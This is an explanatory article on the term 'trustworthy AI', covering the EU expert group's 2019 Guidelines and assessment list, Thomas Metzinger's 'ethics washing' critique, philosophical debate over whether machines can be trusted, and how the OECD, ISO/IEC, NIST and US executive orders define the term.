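# "Trustworthy AI": the policy term, its definitions and its critics

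## What did the EU's experts mean by "trustworthy AI"?

Trustworthy AI is a policy term for artificial intelligence that meets a stated list of legal, ethical and technical requirements. The European Union, the United States government and the OECD, an economic organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, have all used the term, but their lists differ. Most people come across the term at work. Companies find it in compliance manuals such as Bitkom's *Trustworthy & Responsible AI* (2026), the German digital industry association's guide to applying the EU's AI law in daily practice. University staff may find it in guidance such as the University of Edinburgh's *EU Guidelines for AI Systems*, which presents the EU's requirements as advice on using generative AI.

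Those requirements come from the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which a group of 52 experts wrote for the European Commission, the EU's executive, and published on 8 April 2019. The Guidelines are not binding, but the OECD adopted the phrase "trustworthy AI" a month after their publication, and EU lawmakers drew on them when writing the AI Act, which is binding law.

### Where the phrase came from

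Computer companies were promising trustworthiness long before people called for trustworthy AI. In January 2002 Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff that "Trustworthy Computing" was the company's highest priority. He meant software that stayed available, kept attackers out and protected customers' data.

Researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn patterns from data, later adopted the term "trustworthy machine learning" for the study of robustness, privacy, fairness and explainability as measurable properties. To test robustness, a researcher might alter an image by amounts too small for a person to notice and count how often the model changes its answer. Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee, limits how far any one person's record can shift a program's output. Fairness researchers compare error rates between groups. Explainability is harder to measure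 because an explanation has to suit the person receiving it, but researchers can delete the inputs that supposedly drove a decision and see whether the decision changes.

The Commission had wider aims, some of them commercial. In April 2018 it adopted an AI strategy that combined more investment, preparation for social and economic change, and a suitable ethical and legal framework. European firms had fallen behind American and Chinese ones, and officials hoped that ethics would set European AI apart. A news report, *EU unveils ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence* (2019), quoted Andrus Ansip, then a vice-president of the Commission, as saying that ethical AI could become "a competitive advantage for Europe". The economic reasoning was that people won't use AI they distrust, and that they can't benefit from AI unless they use it.

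### The experts' brief

On 14 June 2018 the Commission appointed its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG). Its members came from universities, business and civil society (European Commission, *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance*, 2018). The group had to write ethics guidelines for the people who build and use AI, and policy and investment recommendations for governments and EU institutions. The register entry in EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) also lists helping the Commission prepare legislation as one of the group's tasks.

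*The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha 2019) gives the fullest account of how the experts worked. Nathalie Smuha coordinated the group from inside the Commission, so her account is sympathetic. The group had six months to produce a draft and three more to revise it. Nine months was not unusual for a Commission expert group, but this one had 52 members and two reports to write, and some members complained about the schedule. Its rules called for consensus, with a vote only if consensus failed, and any member could refuse to sign and write a dissent. Nobody did, although one member publicly attacked the result as soon as it appeared.

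By then governments, companies and campaigners had already published many lists of ethical principles for AI. The experts wanted to go further and tell developers what to do in practice. Without such guidance, Smuha wrote, signing up to voluntary guidelines could become "an empty PR-exercise".

### From rights to requirements

The Guidelines define Trustworthy AI by three components, each necessary but none sufficient on its own. The AI should be lawful, complying with all applicable laws. It should be ethical, respecting ethical principles even where no law requires it. And it should be robust, because well-meant systems can still cause harm by accident. A chatbot that keeps lonely people talking late into the night might be legal but unethical. A well-meant program for reading X-rays isn't robust if it goes wrong whenever a hospital buys a new scanner.

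The experts wanted the whole arrangement around an AI system to be trustworthy, including the people and organisations that develop, deploy and use it. This was their answer to some commenters who had objected that trust belongs between people and makes no sense for a machine.

The experts named three components but gave guidance on only two. They largely left lawful AI aside, reasoning that existing legal duties apply anyway and that guidelines can neither add to them nor exempt anyone from them. A company could therefore work carefully through the whole document and still not know whether its product was legal.

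For the ethical part, the experts started from fundamental rights, chiefly those in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and derived principles and then practical aims from them. The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), released for public comment, illustrates this with human dignity. If every person has inherent worth, people should be free to make choices about their own lives, which gives a principle of autonomy. To choose freely, they need to know what they are agreeing to, so informed consent becomes a practical aim.

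The final text of the Guidelines has four principles. Respect for human autonomy means that AI should not coerce, deceive or manipulate people. Prevention of harm covers physical and mental harm, with special attention to vulnerable people. Fairness requires a just distribution of benefits and burdens, free of unfair bias, and a real chance for people to contest decisions about them. Explicability means that organisations should be open about what a system is for and, as far as possible, able to explain its decisions to those affected. Where nobody can explain a particular output, the experts wanted substitutes, such as records that let someone trace what the system did.

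From these principles they derived seven requirements. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises them, and the Guidelines spell out what each involves. One demand from each gives the flavour:

1. Human agency and oversight. A person should be able to step in. The experts described three ways to arrange this: someone can intervene in every decision ("human-in-the-loop"), someone can help design the system and then monitor it ("human-on-the-loop"), or someone can oversee its wider effects and decide whether to use it at all ("human-in-command").
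2. Technical robustness and safety. The system should have a fallback plan for when something goes wrong, such as asking a human operator before it continues.
3. Privacy and data governance. An organisation that handles personal data should lay down who may see the data and in what circumstances.
4. Transparency. People should know when they are dealing with a machine.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. People with disabilities should be able to use the system.
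6. Societal and environmental well-being. Developers should examine how much energy the system consumes, including during training, and prefer less harmful options.
7. Accountability. Auditors should be able to assess the algorithms, the data and the design process.

An engineer can quickly check some of these requirements, such as whether a chatbot tells users that it is a chatbot. Others, such as the requirement that AI benefit society and future generations, raise political questions that could take years to debate. The requirements cover all four of the researchers' measurable properties, but much of the rest concerns how an organisation behaves, which testing the software alone can't reveal.

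The last layer is an assessment list, which turns each requirement into questions for a development team to answer about its own system.

### The draft, the comments and the pilot

The experts published their draft on 18 December 2018 and received more than 500 comments. In the draft, trustworthy AI had only two components, "ethical purpose" and technical robustness, and the first combined legal and moral duties. Many commenters objected, and some suspected "ethics washing", the use of ethical talk to put off binding rules. According to Smuha, the group set up a small legal task force to review the document, and "lawful" became a separate component in the final text.

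The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines* also had five principles. Four came from medical ethics (do good, do no harm, preserve autonomy, be just), and the fifth was explicability. The group dropped "do good" from the final list after a debate that Smuha counts among its most controversial. The change matters because developers would otherwise have been expected to show that a system was worth building. Some of the idea survives in the sixth requirement.

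The final version cut the draft's ten requirements to seven, mostly by merging them. It combined robustness with safety, privacy with data governance, non-discrimination with "design for all", and human oversight with respect for human autonomy. It kept transparency and accountability as separate requirements. Only societal and environmental well-being was new as a heading.

In response to comments, the experts also widened their aim from the draft's Trustworthy AI "made in Europe" to all AI applied in Europe, wherever its makers were. The draft's wording would have left out most of the AI that Europeans use. Commenters also asked what to do when principles conflict. The experts had conceded in the draft that there was "no set way to deal with such trade-offs", and they added a section on the subject to the final text.

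The experts did not have time to test their assessment list before the deadline, so they published it as a pilot version. Organisations tested it from 26 June to 1 December 2019. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the AI HLEG's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), and DataEthics' *New Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* mentions fifty in-depth interviews with selected companies. On the web page of the finished tool, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the experts said that in response they had cut the number of questions, removed overlaps, separated legal obligations from recommendations, and used fewer adjectives that were open to interpretation.

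The final list, known as ALTAI, came out on 17 July 2020 as a document and a prototype web tool. Organisations use it to assess their own systems, and no outsider has to check their answers. Inside Global Tech's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020) pointed out that organisations could add or ignore questions as they saw fit. The 2018 draft had promised a mechanism for formally endorsing the Guidelines. When ALTAI appeared, companies still had no certification scheme or other formal way to show that they followed the list.

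### Why a list does not settle a case

A development team that does everything asked of it and answers every question honestly can still get stuck, as an invented example with easy numbers shows.

A bank uses a model to flag loan applicants who are likely to default, and it turns down the people flagged. The applicants belong to two groups of 100. If everyone got a loan, 50 people in group A would default and 20 in group B. (Why the groups differ is an important question, perhaps the most important one, but leave it aside for now.) The model performs as follows:

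| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters | 50 | 20 |
| Good payers | 50 | 80 |
| Defaulters flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Good payers wrongly flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Share of defaulters caught | 80% | 80% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Share of good payers wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% |

The bank's model treats the two groups alike by two measures of fairness, but not by a third. It catches the same share of defaulters in both groups, and in each group four out of five people it flags would indeed default. But among people who would have repaid the loan, those in group A have a one in five chance of being turned down, compared with one in twenty in group B.

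The bank's engineers haven't made a mistake. If a group has *d* defaulters and *g* good payers, the model correctly flags 0.8*d* defaulters. Four flags in five are correct, so there are 0.8*d*/4, or 0.2*d*, wrong flags. The model therefore wrongly flags 0.2*d*/*g* of the good payers, which is 0.2 × 50/50, or 20%, in group A and 0.2 × 20/80, or 5%, in group B. As long as the two groups default at different rates and both 80% figures stay the same, the third figure has to differ between them.

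So the bank has to compromise. It could wrongly flag 12 more good payers in group B, which would equalise the third measure but help nobody. It could cut the share of good payers wrongly flagged in group A to 5% while keeping four flags in five correct, but then it would catch only 10 of the group's 50 defaulters instead of 40. Or it could look for better information about applicants in group A, perhaps in their bank statements, but that could conflict with the requirement on privacy. The experts had warned in the draft that correcting bias might conflict with protecting privacy.

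The fifth requirement is to avoid unfair bias, but it doesn't specify which of the three percentages the bank should equalise. In the 2019 version of the assessment list, the experts asked whether a team had a working definition of fairness and whether it had considered others before choosing. The bank could answer yes to both questions whichever of the three measures it chose.

The Guidelines prescribe a procedure for conflicts like this one. Developers should identify the interests and values at stake, acknowledge the trade-off openly, and evaluate it by the risk it poses to ethical principles and fundamental rights. They should give reasons for their decision and document it. Whoever decides should answer for the choice and keep reviewing it. The Guidelines treat some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute, so nobody may weigh them against other things. If the developers can find no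 ethically acceptable trade-off, the system "should not proceed in that form".

This would improve on what many lenders do. The bank would have to write down that honest borrowers in group A bear a heavier burden and why it accepts that, and a regulator or journalist might later read the explanation. But the bank would still decide what is acceptable. Two banks could follow the procedure exactly, one equalising the share of correct flags and the other the share of good payers turned away, and both could call their models Trustworthy AI. In 2025, Responsible AI UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* still described fairness, transparency and related principles as hard to measure and open to different interpretations.

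## Why did Thomas Metzinger call it "ethics washing" and "conceptual nonsense"?

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, represented Europe's universities in the expert group. He and another member drafted a list of forbidden uses of AI, which would have taken some decisions out of developers' hands. He was so unhappy with what became of the list that he attacked the Guidelines in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* within a day of their publication.

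Metzinger's article made two charges that people often conflate. His political charge was that companies had used the ethics debate to hold off regulation, which he called "ethics washing". His charge about language was that the idea of trustworthy AI is "conceptual nonsense", because only people can be trustworthy. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, rightly separates the two, since a company could use a sound concept to hold off regulation and a regulator could use a muddled one in good faith.

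Metzinger's article also praised the Guidelines. In the excerpts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he calls them a compromise he isn't proud of, but still "the best in the world on the subject". Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, quotes him calling their grounding in European values "excellent" and their choice of principles "at least acceptable". He thought the group had ruined the part about long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies.

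### The missing red lines

Klöver and Fanta's 2019 article *No red lines*, published in English by the research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, gives the fullest account of the quarrel. Metzinger told them that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online fashion retailer Zalando, had the job of defining what Europe should never do with AI. The list they drew up over several workshops included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

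Metzinger says industry members then pressed the group to drop the term "red lines". The final text uses neither that term nor "non-negotiable", and lists the same four subjects as "critical concerns". Metzinger complained that the document no longer contained any non-negotiable principles. That goes too far, since the Guidelines still treat human dignity as absolute. But an absolute right is much vaguer than a ban. A company selling cameras that identify passers-by can claim to respect human dignity, but it couldn't claim to comply with a ban on identifying them.

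Klöver and Fanta counted 26 industry representatives among the 52 members, including those from lobbying associations. They also counted four ethics experts and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, a member of the group, thought industry was far too dominant. The software company SAP was linked to the group through its own AI expert, the lobby association DigitalEurope, and the group's chairman, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. Pachl said that DigitalEurope's head, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, had made sure the red lines were removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

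The group decided by consensus, so a determined bloc with half the seats didn't need a majority. Metzinger himself didn't write a dissent. Members didn't divide strictly by employer, since Bergmann worked for one of the companies.

The group also cut a section on long-term risks, in which Metzinger and others had warned that AI systems might one day escape human control, become conscious or develop their own morality. He thought this very unlikely but worth attention. According to Klöver and Fanta, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if the section stayed. The article quotes neither of them. Only a footnote remained, recording that some members took such risks seriously and many others thought them unrealistic.

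The charge of ethics washing fits this episode poorly, because the two people who reportedly objected were academics. Klöver and Fanta do note, however, that Floridi had recently been willing to advise Google on an ethics board. The subject still returned in the AI Act, whose introductory recitals mention problems of control and of alignment with human intent among the risks of the most powerful models.

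### Did ethics replace law?

Metzinger didn't invent the term "ethics washing", which appears in the subtitle of Wagner's 2018 essay *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*. Freiman lists related tactics that Floridi catalogued in 2019. In "ethics shopping", a company picks the principles that justify what it already does, and in "ethics lobbying", it promotes self-regulation while campaigning against new laws.

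There is some evidence that work on the guidelines delayed work on regulation. Klöver and Fanta report that the group broke off its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared that the ethics guidelines wouldn't be ready in time. That would have suited companies that wanted to put off regulation. However, as Smuha pointed out, the Commission had never given the group power to write binding rules, so it couldn't have made the Guidelines law even if it had wanted to.

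The group's policy recommendations, published in June 2019, went further than its critics expected. The group had earlier dropped the term "red lines", but it now called for a ban on mass scoring of individuals by AI. Pachl, the consumer advocate, and Bonefeld-Dahl, the lobbyist, shared responsibility for drafting the recommendations. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's first bans took effect in February 2025.

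| Proposed red line | Expert group's recommendations, June 2019 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons research | Monitor and restrict development | Excludes military uses from the law |
| Scoring of citizens | Ban mass scoring | Bans it where it leads to unjustified or unrelated disadvantages |
| Automatic identification by face | Allow only where necessary and proportionate | Restricts it, with a partial ban on live use by police |
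| AI in disguise | Make disclosure compulsory | Requires disclosure |

Scoring comes closest to a true red line. The Act forbids companies and public authorities to rate people on their behaviour or character if the rating hurts them in an unrelated part of life or out of proportion to what they did. A city couldn't, for example, refuse someone a flat because they once crossed the road on a red light. A bank may still calculate a credit score, subject to the rules for high-risk systems.

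The rules on facial identification are much looser. Police may not use it live in public places, except to look for certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. They generally need a judge or an independent authority to approve each use. They may also search recorded footage under separate conditions. Supporters of these exceptions can point to cases such as the search for a kidnapped child, but the Act requires weighing the ban against the benefits of an exception, which Metzinger's idea of a red line rules out.

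Metzinger got most of what he wanted on AI in disguise. If a system talks to people, the company must design it so that users know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Systems that the law authorises for detecting crime are exempt, but an ordinary company that passes its chatbot off as a human employee would break the law.

Metzinger did not get the restrictions he wanted on weapons. In *Geist aus der Flasche* (2021), an interview with the German academic magazine *Forschung & Lehre*, he complained that the draft Act dismissed the subject in one sentence, and he blamed the arms lobby. The gap is large whatever its cause, but a simpler explanation is that the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states. Metzinger himself recalled that some of the experts had wanted to leave weapons to national governments.

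The ethics debate didn't prevent a law, and it is hard to show that it delayed one by much. The EU began applying the AI Act's first bans less than four years after proposing the Act, while its general data protection law took more than six years. The charge of ethics washing holds up better as an account of how the Guidelines were written, because people with products to sell held half the seats in the expert group, and the group changed proposed prohibitions into "concerns".

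By 2020 Metzinger's complaint had become that the Commission was moving towards law without ethics. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, he and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, reviewed the Commission's White Paper on AI, a plan for future legislation. They welcomed its proposal for compulsory checks before AI systems go on sale, but disliked limiting the checks to "high-risk" sectors. The Commission had published the plan without waiting for the group's final results, and they concluded that the group's few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

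Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024), in *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, looked for industry's influence in the wording of the Guidelines. They call "trustworthy AI" an "empty signifier", the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's term for a word open enough that groups with different aims can unite behind it. They don't mean that the phrase is useless. Its vagueness helped to bring lawyers, ethicists and companies into one project. They do think that the companies got the better of the bargain, and they give three reasons:

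- The Guidelines take the spread of AI for granted and bring in ethics afterwards, like a fire extinguisher.
- They discuss conflicts between one ethical principle and another, but hardly any between ethics and profit. When Amazon's hiring software turned out to be biased against women, fairness clashed with the saving from cheap screening.
- The assessment list puts its questions to a "you" who can only be a manager or owner of the company.

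The first of these is overstated, since the Guidelines' advice on trade-offs and human oversight allows for not using a system at all. The third seems the strongest, because it explains why the other two matter. If the company answers the questions and nobody checks its answers, the company decides how much profit to give up for fairness.

Attacks on ethics washing can easily turn into attacks on ethics. Van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, reports that the legal scholar Elettra Bietti warned against confusing the two. Metzinger didn't confuse them, since he wanted more ethicists. He and Coeckelbergh criticized the Commission for ignoring the group's proposal for 720 professorships in AI ethics.

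Van Maanen himself thinks that lists of principles are open to abuse and that ethicists should start from particular cases. The philosophers Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin had seen this approach work in the 1970s on an American commission on medical research. Its members usually agreed about what to do in a specific case and disagreed only when they turned to principles. The EU's experts, by contrast, agreed on four principles but disagreed about specific uses. One likely reason is that none of them had to give up a product to endorse "fairness", as some might have under a ban on facial identification.

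### Can a machine be trustworthy?

Metzinger's other charge rests on the distinction philosophers draw between trust and reliance. People rely on a shelf to hold their books. If the shelf collapses, they may be annoyed, but it would be odd for them to feel betrayed.

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) uses this distinction to argue against the expert group, comparing three accounts of trust. On the rational account, trusting someone means predicting, from the evidence, that they will do what is needed. On the affective account, it also means expecting goodwill from them. On the normative account, it means expecting them to do what they ought to do and holding them responsible if they don't. All three accounts involve confidence, a belief in the other person's competence, and some vulnerability, but only the affective and normative accounts allow for betrayal.

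A program that spots tumours can satisfy the rational account, since it may be very good at its job, and a patient may have confidence in it and suffer if it fails. But it feels no goodwill towards the patient, and nobody can sensibly blame it. Ryan then argues that the rational account doesn't describe trust at all, using an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter. A sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal penalties. They can rely on him to behave, but they would hardly call him trustworthy. If prediction amounts only to reliance, and AI allows nothing more, then AI can be reliable but never trustworthy. Ryan would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI".

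The employer example is the weak point, because it relies on the employer's bad motives and a tumour detector has no motives. The example shows that motives matter when we judge people, which few would deny, but not that they must matter when we judge anything else.

Ryan wrote only about narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. Many current systems are far more general, but the argument still applies because a wider range of skills doesn't by itself give a system goodwill or moral responsibility. A related argument may apply less well to current systems. *(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023) argues that trust helps people cope with being vulnerable because those they trust can respond to that trust, and that narrow AI can't. Today a user can tell a chatbot that a great deal depends on its answer, and the answer may change. It is much harder to say whether that counts as responding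 to trust in the way a friend would.

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, reject the demand for human psychology. They define trustworthiness as a strong disposition to meet one's obligations, and they argue that a machine's obligations come from its function. That function may be what the designer intended, or it may be whatever earlier machines of that kind did that explains why people keep making them. People keep making knives because earlier knives cut things, so a knife ought to cut. If the two functions conflict, the second takes priority. A cancer detector designed not to recognise the simplest tumours is therefore untrustworthy even if it works exactly as designed, because people keep making cancer detectors to find tumours.

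This account also gives a reason why each requirement belongs on the list, which the Guidelines do not. Simion and Kelp argue that a credit-scoring system should be explainable because rejected applicants need to know how to improve their chances. A diagnostic system may not need to be explainable to patients, since most of them couldn't follow the explanation. The list of requirements would then depend on what the system is used for.

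Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, replied to four philosophers, including J. Adam Carter. Carter had objected with the example of YouTube's recommendation system, whose function is to keep people watching and which has done so partly by recommending conspiracy theories. If any function can create the relevant obligations, a system that performs this one superbly is as trustworthy as a system can be. Simion and Kelp could respond by counting only functions that involve representing the world accurately, such as finding tumours or recognising faces. But that would exclude not only YouTube's system but also a program that writes useful code, since the program's job is to be useful rather than to describe anything.

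The objection is serious. Keeping people watching benefits YouTube and its advertisers but may harm the viewer. To get the right answer, the theory has to specify whose benefit counts, which is the sort of ethical question the function was supposed to settle.

A more modest defence may be enough. In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (2023), Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues argue that trust in AI and trust between people share a core but are different. In *Two Dogmas of Trustworthy AI* (2024), Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati add that the objection depends on two assumptions, one about how trustworthy AI relates to trust between people and the other about whether "trust" is meant literally. Giving up either one is enough to answer the objection. Ordinary language has many parallels, such as "a healthy breakfast", which people accept as meaningful even though a breakfast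 can't be in good health.

Others treat "trustworthy AI" as shorthand. In an example Freiman discusses, someone who trusts a bridge is really trusting the people who built and maintain it. Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, holds that the technology must be reliable and the people and institutions around it must be trustworthy, which is close to the Guidelines' position. Metzinger has used the phrase that way himself. In their 2020 article, he and Coeckelbergh repeated that there were "fundamental conceptual problems" with calling a technology trustworthy, then wrote a few paragraphs later that "Facebook AI is not Trustworthy AI". Readers understood them, so the phrase isn't literally nonsense, although philosophers still disagree about whether "trust" is the best word.

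### Who takes the blame?

Ryan and Freiman also worry that if people come to see the machine as the thing they trust, they may blame it when it fails, instead of the company that made it. Ryan imagines a carmaker that denies responsibility for a crash on the grounds that the car made its own decisions.

After a chatbot on Air Canada's website misinformed a customer about discounts for bereaved travellers, the airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to compensate the customer. But Air Canada didn't need the phrase "trustworthy AI" to make this argument, and neither Ryan nor Freiman shows that the phrase makes such excuses more likely to succeed. In the EU, accountability is one of the seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and the AI Act places its duties on companies and other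 organisations. The phrase has stayed in use, as Freiman expected it would regardless of what philosophers said.

In the op-ed, Metzinger warned that good, robust AI would make an untrustworthy company or government more effective at behaving badly. This point doesn't depend on what "trust" means. A system that identifies faces accurately and treats every ethnic group alike could help police find a missing child, but it could also help them find everyone who attended a protest. The Guidelines try to deal with this by defining Trustworthy AI to include the people who use a system. But a developer usually assesses the software before selling it, and can't know everything customers will do with it.

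## Do the OECD, the United States and the AI summits mean the same thing?

The expert group counted the people who run an AI system as part of what has to be trustworthy. Other bodies that use the phrase apply it to different things and list different criteria. Governments have also put "trustworthy" into a series of joint declarations, usually without listing any criteria.

### The definitions side by side

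The OECD wrote its version at the same time as the EU wrote its own. A group of more than 50 experts met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, and the OECD's digital policy committee approved a draft in mid-March, three weeks before the Guidelines came out. Ministers adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) on 22 May. It has five principles for anyone who develops or uses AI and five recommendations for governments, such as investing in research and retraining workers. The ministers hoped to make trustworthiness "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace", much as Ansip had hoped for Europe.

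In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China and Russia, welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD's. By 2024, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions had endorsed the OECD principles themselves.

The OECD has revised the text twice. In November 2023 it changed only the definition of an AI system, mainly to make clear that the principles cover programs that generate text or images and programs that keep changing after release. In May 2024 it added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that misbehaves. It also asked developers to prepare for misuse as well as normal use, and to deal with misinformation that AI amplifies while respecting freedom of expression. The 2024 text also mentions environmental sustainability explicitly.

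The OECD avoids the word "ethics" because it says ethics varies between cultures, and prefers terms it considers more specific, such as "fairness". But "fairness" would not be much more specific for the bank with three conflicting measures of it.

ISO/IEC TR 24028, a 2020 technical report on trustworthiness in AI from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines trustworthiness differently, as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. The definition has no fixed list of qualities, because the ones that matter depend on the product. It has the advantage of requiring evidence, but stakeholders expect different things. A shopkeeper may expect a face-recognition camera to catch known shoplifters, while customers expect the shop not to scan their faces at all, and no test result will satisfy both.

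The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. It does its intended job dependably, which NIST calls "valid and reliable". It doesn't endanger people or property, and it withstands attacks and unexpected events. Its makers are open about how they built it and answer for the results. People can understand how it works and what its outputs mean. It also protects privacy and treats people fairly, which includes managing harmful bias. NIST treats "valid and reliable" as the foundation for the other characteristics, so a program that misreads most X-rays isn't trustworthy even if its makers are open about it.

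NIST is more open than most about conflicts between items on its list. A model that is easy to interpret may be less accurate. Protecting privacy can also reduce accuracy when data are scarce, and this can make a system less fair. Suppose a hospital has records of only 40 patients with a rare disease and adds random noise to protect their identities. The noise may hide the pattern a diagnostic program needs, making the program less accurate for those patients. NIST writes that analysis can reveal such trade-offs but not how to resolve them. Its roadmap for the framework lists guidance on trade-offs among the work still to do.

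NIST also says that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which is hard to reconcile with its advice on balancing them. If the weakest characteristic sets the level, and privacy is already a system's weak point, then giving up some privacy for better accuracy makes the system less trustworthy, however much accuracy improves.

| | What it contains | What sets it apart | Whom it addresses |
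|---|---|---|---|
| EU Guidelines (2019) | Three components, four principles, seven requirements | Makes human oversight a requirement of its own and names obedience to law as a component | Developers, deployers and users |
| OECD Recommendation (2019, revised 2023 and 2024) | Five principles: growth and well-being; rights and democratic values; transparency; robustness and safety; accountability | Makes economic growth part of the first principle and tells governments what to do about research and jobs | Governments and anyone active in AI |
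| ISO/IEC TR 24028 (2020) | One definition, no fixed list | Requires verification and leaves the content to stakeholders | Anyone who writes or applies technical standards |
| NIST framework (2023) | Seven characteristics | Makes everything else depend on whether the system works | Organisations that build or use AI |

These differences would matter in practice. Imagine a program that screens job applications accurately, explains its decisions and treats men and women alike, but uses a great deal of electricity and replaces 200 recruiters. It does well on NIST's seven characteristics, none of which is about energy use or employment. Under the Guidelines, its makers should have looked for a design that uses less electricity. The OECD would also raise the electricity use, and would ask the government to help the recruiters find new work. Under the ISO and IEC definition, the program's trustworthiness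 depends on whether the recruiters count as stakeholders and what they were entitled to expect.

None of the four texts binds companies. An OECD recommendation is a political commitment by governments, which are expected to do their best to carry it out. ISO and IEC technical reports provide information rather than set requirements, and NIST describes its framework as voluntary.

### The phrase in American politics

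Donald Trump put "trustworthy AI" into an executive order before Joe Biden did. *Executive Order 13960*, which Trump signed in December 2020, in his last weeks in office, promoted the use of trustworthy AI in the federal government. Its principles required agencies' own AI systems to be lawful, accurate, secure, understandable and regularly monitored, among other things. Agencies also had to draw up inventories of the AI they used. The order's stated aims included better services and public trust in the technology, according to the White House's *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Government*. Congress later told the White House budget office to consider the order's principles when writing its guidance for agencies, according to the *Historical and Revision Notes* to the US Code.

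Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, had "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" in its title and applied well beyond government offices. It covered civil rights, workers and competition, and it directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. This was a rare case of a "trustworthy AI" policy imposing a duty on companies. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, and left his own 2020 order in place.

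A notice above NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) repeats an instruction from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion", and climate change. None of those terms is among the framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, so NIST could comply and keep all seven headings. It would be difficult to keep some of the text beneath them, such as the sentence explaining that fairness includes "concerns for equality and equity".

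The United States government told its standards agency to delete all mention of misinformation and climate change from a framework for trustworthy AI. Fourteen months earlier, the OECD, of which the United States is a member, had added misinformation and environmental sustainability to its principles for trustworthy AI.

NIST has not finished the revision. In a March briefing, NIST (2026) listed the revised framework among its future work, and its website still describes the new version as in progress. Meanwhile NIST has started a project on "Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure". In *Concept Note*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) proposed it as a profile, meaning advice on applying the framework to systems such as power grids. They say it will address the framework's characteristics of trustworthiness, but their examples are mostly about dependability: controllers that fail safely, monitoring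 systems hardened against attack, and software that alerts human supervisors as its performance declines. They don't mention fairness or privacy individually. Those priorities make sense for a program that balances the load on a power grid, but they also show how much the meaning of "trustworthy" can shift even when the list of characteristics stays the same.

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). "Superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities, but the order applies the term to AI in general. *AI by any other name?* (Dickey) reports that legal definitions stayed the same for the time being. By the next day NIST had rewritten its AI programme's web page but kept the word "trustworthy", and it now promises better testing for "Trustworthy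 SI". Other agencies were slower. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some still wrote "AI" in December.

The renaming came with an accord between the White House and AI companies. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them.

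### What governments signed

Between 2023 and early 2026, the word "trustworthy" appeared in every major AI summit declaration and in the G7's principles. The last two rows of the table show later developments.

| Text | Key wording | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima principles, October 2023 | "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" | The G7 countries and the EU |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU |
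| Seoul, May 2024 | "safe, secure, and trustworthy" | Ten countries, including the US, and the EU |
| Paris, February 2025 | "safe, secure and trustworthy", after "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical" | About 60 countries, including China and India, but not the US or UK |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" | 90 countries, including the US and China, the EU and a UN agency |
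| Call for control, September 2026 | "human direction, oversight and control" | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission at publication |
| Paris, November 2026 | "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all" | Nine countries and nine companies |

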